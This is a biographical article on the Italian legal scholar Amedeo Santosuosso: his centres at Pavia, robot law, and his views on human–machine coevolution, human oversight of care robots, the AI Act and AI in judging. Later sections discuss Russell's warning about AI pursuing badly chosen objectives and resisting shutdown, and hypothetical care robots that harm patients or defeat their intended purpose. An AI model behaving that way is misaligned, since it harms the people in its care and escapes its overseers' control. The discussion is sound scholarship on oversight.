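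The centre never dropped biology altogether, but these later schools taught students and young lawyers about tools that might change their own work. At the 2002 meeting, by contrast, scientists had taught serving judges about a science that was already causing disputes.

### His teaching posts

Santosuosso taught throughout these years without a permanent university chair. At Pavia he was an adjunct professor (*professore a contratto*), hired to teach a particular course. The course was called Law and Life Sciences until 2010, when it became Law, Science and New Technologies, in line with the centre's widening interests. His two CVs list the following posts.

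| Period | Institution | Post and subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 to 2010–11 | University of Milan | Adjunct professor, The New Dimensions of Individual Liberty |
| 2004–05 to 2021–22 | University of Pavia | Adjunct professor, Law and Life Sciences, later Law, Science and New Technologies |
| 2008–09 | University of Milan and European School of Molecular Medicine | Visiting professor on a joint doctoral course, Law and Life Sciences |
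| From 2012–13 | IUSS Pavia | Adjunct professor, Law, Science and Emerging Technologies |
| September 2021 to January 2023 | European University Institute, Florence | Part-time professor |
| From October 2022 | IUSS Pavia | Fixed-term professor, philosophy of law |

He was also briefly a scholar in residence at Boston College Law School in 2005 and again in 2007, and became a fellow of the Center for Legal Innovation at Vermont Law School in 2015.

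For the last post in the table, IUSS Pavia gives his position as "Full Professor" at the top of his staff page, but describes him in the biography below as an "Extraordinary Professor on a defined-time", meaning that he has a fixed-term appointment.

### The centre closes

The ECLT was still working normally at the end of 2022. In the University of Pavia's *Decreto del Presidente* (2022), signed that December, Garagna appointed Maria Laura Fiorina to coordinate the scientific side of the next winter school. Fiorina had co-written a report on the first innovation course for the 2015 book. The school took place in February 2023, and Santosuosso was one of its three leaders.

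IUSS Pavia's biography says that the centre closed in 2023, without giving a reason. No decision by the University of Pavia to close it has been found. The agenda in the university's *Senato Accademico Seduta del 18 dicembre 2023* (2024) lists "updates" on interdepartmental research centres but does not name them. The university's list, *Interdepartmental research centres*, still included the ECLT in August 2026, perhaps because nobody had updated it.

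Santosuosso's move to IUSS may have been connected to the closure. His adjunct post at Pavia ended with the 2021–22 academic year, and he started at IUSS that October. But he remained the ECLT's scientific director until it closed, and he had been teaching at both institutions for a decade, so the dates alone don't show whether the two events were connected.

### A new centre at IUSS

In 2024 Santosuosso set up the International Center on Law, Science and New Technologies (ICLT) at IUSS, with Nicola Canessa and Mario Martina as co-proposers. It opened with a public event on 9 May. Its scientific board includes several people from the old centre: Garagna, Zuccotti, Goodenough and Marta Tomasi, an editor of the 2015 book. Silvana Castano, whose group developed the document builder for judges, is also on the board.

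IUSS Pavia's *International Center on Law Science and New Technologies* sets out five lines of research. One, with the lawyers' network Grimaldi Alliance, is an online archive of rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Like ALST, it uses a structured set of concepts to help people find and connect legal materials. Another covers AI in medicine and biology, especially human reproduction. The others cover neuroscience and cognitive robots, decision-making with AI, and the governance of sustainable development.

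The work on decisions links the ICLT with CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, where Goodenough also works. Their main shared subject is computable contracts, especially in insurance. A computable contract has terms written so that a program can apply them to the facts. If a travel policy promises €200 when a flight lands more than three hours late, a program can check the landing time and approve the payment. A clause that requires the traveller to take "reasonable care" of a suitcase would be much harder for a program to apply, because someone has to judge what was reasonable.

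CodeX was well represented at the ICLT's first international conference, on 12–14 March 2025. The programme, IUSS Pavia's *International Conference* (2025), lists CodeX's director Roland Vogl, Megan Ma and Goodenough for the opening round table, along with Santosuosso and the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor. According to IUSS Pavia's *International Conference "SciLawTech* (2025), the second day covered computable contracts in the morning and intellectual property in the age of generative AI in the afternoon. On the last day, the Court of Appeal and the Milan Bar Association joined the organisers in the main hall of the Milan Tribunale to discuss generative AI and the legal professions.

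IUSS set up the ICLT for five years, so it should run until 2029. In May 2026 the school still listed Santosuosso as the ICLT's director, but no record of ICLT events from that year has been found.

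## From biolaw to robots and artificial intelligence

### Robots as products and as agents

Santosuosso turned to robots in 2011, while the ECLT was still working mainly on genetics and the brain. According to Freedom of Research, he took part in euRobotics, a European project to coordinate robotics research, in 2011 and 2012 and co-wrote its green paper on a legal framework for robots. The European Commission normally issues green papers to invite comments on possible new laws, so the project could only suggest one.

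The French lawyer Bensoussan (2015), in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?*, dates the suggestion to 31 December 2012. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013), a notice from Würzburg, confirms that the centre helped to develop it. Neither source describes what the green paper proposed on liability or legal personality. Bensoussan cites it while arguing that a robot is neither a thing nor an animal and needs its own legal status. But he presents that as his own theory, which he had been defending for almost three years, so the green paper may not have included it.

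In *Robots, market and civil liability*, written for a robotics conference in Paris in September 2012, Santosuosso, Boscarato and colleagues (2012) examined whether existing European law could cope with robots, including its rules on market standards, safety and liability for damage. They also asked how far the law could recognise a robot as a subject, meaning something that can have rights and duties. They expected the singularity, the point at which artificial systems reach and overtake human abilities, within a few decades.

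In the same year he published "Robot e diritto: una prima ricognizione" ("Robots and law: a first survey") with Chiara Boscarato and Franco Caroleo. Stradella (2019) cites it on how neuroprostheses (devices connected to the nervous system) can injure the wearer or other people. Suppose a man's artificial hand reads signals from his nerves and crushes a friend's fingers. If he meant to squeeze, he is responsible, but if the device misread the signal, its maker may be at fault, and it may be impossible to tell which happened.

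In *Robotics and the Law*, slides for a talk given in Munich in 2015 or later, Santosuosso and Bottalico described two ways the law could treat a robot. If it is a product, the European rules on machinery, product safety and consumer sales apply. If it is a "non-human agent", an entity able to act, lawyers have to ask how it fits into civil liability and criminal law, and whether it could have "e-personhood". Santosuosso and Bottalico left these questions open.

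They also separated a machine's independence from its cognitive ability, following work by Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini. A landmine explodes without a human decision but can distinguish almost nothing. A targeting system follows a target and calculates trajectories, yet waits for an operator to press the button. The operator makes the final decision but bases it almost entirely on what the machine provides. Santosuosso returned to this problem in 2023 in relation to care robots.

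The European Union has mostly treated robots as products. In 2016 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", according to the World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017). The EU's 2024 AI Act created no such status, and a directive that year extended product liability to software.

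Santosuosso discussed rights for machines in a 2015 article, "The human rights of nonhuman artificial entities: an oxymoron?" Human rights seem by definition to belong to humans, so extending them to nonhuman entities may be a contradiction. His later references to the article only hint at his answer. In *About coevolution of humans and intelligent machines* (2021), he cites it on the ethical and legal relations between humans and other animals. In *L'evoluzione degli esseri umani e delle tecnologie* (2025), he cites it when arguing that people will have to adapt to a world where human reason is not the only way of knowing reality. He evidently thought of machines alongside other non-human beings, but he does not commit to giving them rights in either reference.

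### "Coming back to law"

In *From Biolaw to Technological Innovation in Law*, Santosuosso (2019) described the move away from biolaw as a return to law in general. After more than three decades working on law and biomedicine, then law and the life sciences, then law and technology, he concluded that it makes little sense to create a separate field of law for each science, or even one for technology as a whole.

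If a robot drops a hospital patient, for example, the claim could involve product safety, medical liability, data protection and the employment conditions of the nurse who was supervising. A specialist in "robot law" would need to know all of these. Santosuosso and Bottalico had made a similar point in Munich by showing a diagram with civil, criminal, family and technology law in separate columns and asking the audience what was wrong with it. They argued that technology is not added to society from outside, and that law is already part of it.

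His chapter appeared in *Biolaw and Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, where another contributor, Carlos Romeo Casabona, presented biolaw as an autonomous legal discipline. One practical argument for that view is that a separate field gives lawyers time to learn the science, which Santosuosso had wanted for judges since 2002. He did not abandon the field, and in 2025 he urged biolaw scholars to make the relation between humans and machines one of their main missions. The two positions are consistent only if biolaw is broad enough to include most of law, and he had nearly said so in 2023.

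In 2018 Santosuosso joined COMEST, the commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science and technology. He served until 2025, with one renewal, and in 2023 he coordinated the commission's working group on the ethics of climate engineering. From April to June 2021 he was an expert for the Italian government in the negotiations on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted that November. His IUSS Pavia profile lists these roles but not the positions he took in them.

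### Coevolution

The 2021 article grew out of conversations in California in November 2019 with Oliver Goodenough and Monika Gruter Cheney. They were planning a meeting on the evolution of cooperation for the Gruter Institute, an American body that studies law and behaviour. Santosuosso asked why the subject should be limited to cooperation among humans, and gave a talk on artificial entities at the meeting in October 2020.

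He starts with self-domestication, a theory he takes from the primatologist Richard Wrangham. Like domestic animals, humans are more docile and tolerant than most wild animals. Since no other species could have tamed humans, they may have tamed themselves, perhaps by stopping aggressive individuals from dominating the group. Wrangham thinks something similar happened to bonobos.

Santosuosso concedes that biologists dispute this. Dor Shilton and colleagues, whom he cites, argue that evolution favoured self-control and a motivation to cooperate, helped by language and imagination. They think the comparison with domestic animals overemphasises reduced aggression and neglects social organisation. Santosuosso doesn't choose between the two accounts, which does little harm, since humans came to restrain themselves on either one. He also uses falling rates of violent crime to argue that the balance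 between kindness and aggression can change. This evidence is poor because the news article he cites attributes the fall in homicide to ageing populations, which would not require any change in human nature.

Santosuosso also uses the theory of niche construction, which holds that living things alter their surroundings, and the altered surroundings then affect which of them survive and reproduce. A standard human example is dairy farming. Among people who kept cattle for milk, the ability to digest it as adults spread over many generations. Santosuosso includes machines and laws among the things people make that then change people.

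He thinks robots have recently become a larger part of those surroundings. Factories used to keep them in separate areas so they could not hurt anyone, but with better safety devices and more AI, they began to work side by side with people. So he asks whether humans should domesticate intelligent machines, or whether the machines might develop self-control. He is dissatisfied with both options, because treating machines as tools to domesticate ignores how they affect their users, and expecting them to restrain themselves assumes that AI will evolve much as humans did.

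Santosuosso compares two views of AI's future. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that machines may become more capable than people at a wide range of tasks. People could not then predict the machines' solutions, some of which might do irreversible harm. Russell wants researchers to stop building systems that can pursue any objective and instead build ones whose behaviour is provably beneficial. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that human intelligence cannot easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self, so a superintelligence without human limitations may be a myth. The physicist Roger Penrose said in 2018 that the real risk came from people who believed in such a threat. Mitchell was writing in 2019, and AI has advanced enormously since then.

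Santosuosso rejects an assumption he attributes to Russell's side, that intelligent machines can evolve completely independently of people. Technology is moving onto and into the human body, from wearable devices to direct connections with the nervous system. He argues that humanity has never existed without technology and that people today resemble cyborgs. He uses the Oxford dictionary's definition of a cyborg, a person whose body depends on or is helped by a mechanical or electronic device, which includes anyone with a pacemaker. If humans and machines are merging, neither will develop alone. He concludes that machines will not destroy humanity, and that people will coevolve with the machines they create and will control them, "one way or another", through social, ethical and legal rules.

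This does not answer Russell, whose warning does not depend on machines developing apart from people. A machine that people build, own and consult every day can still pursue a badly chosen objective in a way nobody foresaw, and the more they rely on it, the harder it is to switch off. Coevolution does not protect anyone by itself either, since parasites coevolve with their hosts. The reassurance comes from the claim that people will keep control through rules, which is what Russell doubts. Santosuosso offers no separate argument for that claim, and earlier in the article he says that nobody knows whether regulating AI and keeping humans in the loop is a realistic guide or just an aspiration.

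His closing lines are more careful. He writes that an increase in power usually creates problems of control, and he leaves open what would push enhanced humans towards self-control and away from aggression. He also admits that niche construction needs real selective pressure, such as brain chips that make cyborgs fitter than other people. Until there is evidence of that, "coevolution" is mostly a metaphor for social change. In 2023 Santosuosso repeated that machines would not destroy humanity, but added that coevolution did not guarantee a good outcome and that people remained responsible for their choices.

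### The care robot and the human in the loop

From 2023 he tested these ideas on a more concrete case, the cognitive robot, which senses its surroundings, recognises images and converses, and uses the results to guide its actions. He imagines one working in care that uses sensors to avoid bumping into people and furniture, face recognition to identify the right patient, and generative AI to talk. Different servers, often in different places, process each kind of data and send back the results.

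No person can follow all this in real time. In 2023 Santosuosso concluded that putting a human in the loop of such a machine was impossible or useless. He called "human in the loop" a "magic formula", along with "human-centred AI". Two years later he compared such phrases to exorcism, though he did not object to the wish behind them. He wanted anyone who used the phrase to say where the loop begins and ends, what the person inside it can see and decide, and what happens when that person disagrees with the machine.

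He also changed his account of what the phrase could mean. In 2023 he thought it might express the purpose the makers intended the system to have. By 2025 he went further, asking for an effective ability to control the purposes the system actually pursues and the resulting side effects. This is an improvement, because a robot may not do what its maker intended.

Suppose a care home uses a robot to prevent falls. After three months the staff find that falls have halved, but that residents walk much less because the robot keeps steering them back to their chairs. The staff can discover this without reading the sensor data, by comparing the results with the robot's purpose, and can then have the robot reset. People are able to exercise this kind of control, and it is better than asking a nurse to watch a screen that changes faster than she can read.

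It helps much less with a single mistake. If the robot mistakes one patient for another and hands over the wrong medicine, its purpose was right and the monthly figures may still look good, but the patient has already taken the medicine. Someone would have to decide beforehand which actions the robot must not take without a person's approval. Santosuosso does not discuss this. He rules out using a second artificial system to do the checking that people cannot do, because that would only enlarge the problem. He says "something different" is needed but does not say what. He also asks who should define the purposes but does not answer. His old principle that each person decides about their own body would seem to give the patient a say.

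The difficulty is smaller in court. A civil case can wait an afternoon, so a judge using the Milan group's document builder has time to read and think before writing.

Santosuosso knows cognitive robots partly through Oversonic, the Italian company that makes one called RoBee. In a footnote to the 2025 article, he mentions a scientific collaboration between Oversonic and the ICLT, his centre at IUSS Pavia. IUSS describes a joint programme on neuroscience, cognitive robots and the law, coordinated by the neuropsychologist Gabriella Bottini and Oversonic's Fabio Puglia, who also sits on the centre's scientific board.

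On 19 February 2026 Santosuosso held a public dialogue with Puglia in Pavia. IUSS Pavia's announcement of the event, *The Era of Cognitive Super-Agents* (2026), presented cognitive robots as a new frontier, from neurorehabilitation to the semiconductor industry, and contrasted them with generative AI, which it said was showing limits. The contrast is odd, since Santosuosso says such robots use generative AI to converse.

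The partnership gives a philosopher of law access to a real machine and the people who built it. But a company with an interest in how the law treats its robots also helps to run the research on that question, so his centre is not an independent judge of RoBee. There is no sign that the company's involvement has softened his views, and his doubts about human oversight do little to promote a care robot.

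### The AI Act and training

If a person cannot check a system's every step, the law can require its designers to plan for errors. In 2025 Santosuosso criticised the AI Act for doing too little of this. He took the idea of "redress by design" from the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli, who wants designers to build in backup systems and alternative procedures that can detect and correct wrong decisions. These are meant for mistakes that a system makes even when it works as designed. For example, a program that assesses benefit claims correctly 98 times in 100 will still wrong two people without any technical fault. Redress by design would give those two another route from the start, such as a fresh assessment by a different method.

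His other complaint, that the Act has no mechanism against automation bias, people's tendency to go along with the machine's prediction, is only partly fair. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of it and to disregard or reverse the system's output. But someone can be aware of a bias and still give in to it, especially with many files to finish by a deadline.

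His main remedy is training. He fears that people will become "deskilled", losing their independence and abilities to AI, and wants them instead to gain knowledge and skill by working with it. He calls for investment in schools, universities and the professional training of judges and officials. He says schools are caught in a vicious circle because pupils need teachers who understand AI and many teachers do not. He argues that improving individuals' abilities would by itself create new discrimination, presumably in favour of those who can afford it. He therefore also wants a public debate on how, and within what limits, people should use AI in decisions.

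### AI in judicial decisions

Much of this thinking came from his work with Sartor on a book about public legal decisions. In *Decidere con l'IA. Intelligenze artificiali e naturali nel diritto* ("Deciding with AI"), Santosuosso and Sartor (2024) argue that many cognitive functions will no longer belong to humans alone. People will govern intelligent machines but also be influenced by them, so even a judge who has the final say will not necessarily decide alone.

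The University of Milano-Bicocca's *Presentation of the Book Decidere con l'IA* (2025) lists Francesca Fiecconi, a judge of the Court of Cassation, as a speaker at an event on the book that November. Two months earlier, Italy had passed Law 132 of 23 September 2025 on artificial intelligence. When AI is used in judicial work, Article 15 of the law, quoted in Longo's *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* (2026), reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The AI Act takes a similar approach. It classifies as high-risk the systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, and a recital states that the final decision must remain a human one.

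The Italian rule clearly states who decides and excludes an automated judge, but it is less helpful on AI's influence over human judges, the problem that interests Santosuosso and Sartor. Longo describes a Colombian judge who put four legal questions to ChatGPT in a case about a health benefit and copied the answers into the reasons for his judgment. In August 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that judges may use AI as long as it does not replace human judgment. But it can be very hard to tell from a signed judgment whether AI has done so, because the judge might have reached the same view alone or might have accepted the first plausible answer on the screen.

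Longo worries that human supervision could gradually become a formality as the tools improve. Santosuosso's questions about the loop apply here almost unchanged. A court would need to know which sources the program searched, what it left out, and whether a judge who disagrees with it has time to work out why. A statute can hardly settle all of that in advance, and Law 132 leaves part of it to the Ministry of Justice. The ministry regulates how courts use AI to organise their work and authorises trials of AI tools until the AI Act is fully in force. The same article of the law makes the ministry responsible for training judges and court staff, as Santosuosso had urged earlier that year.
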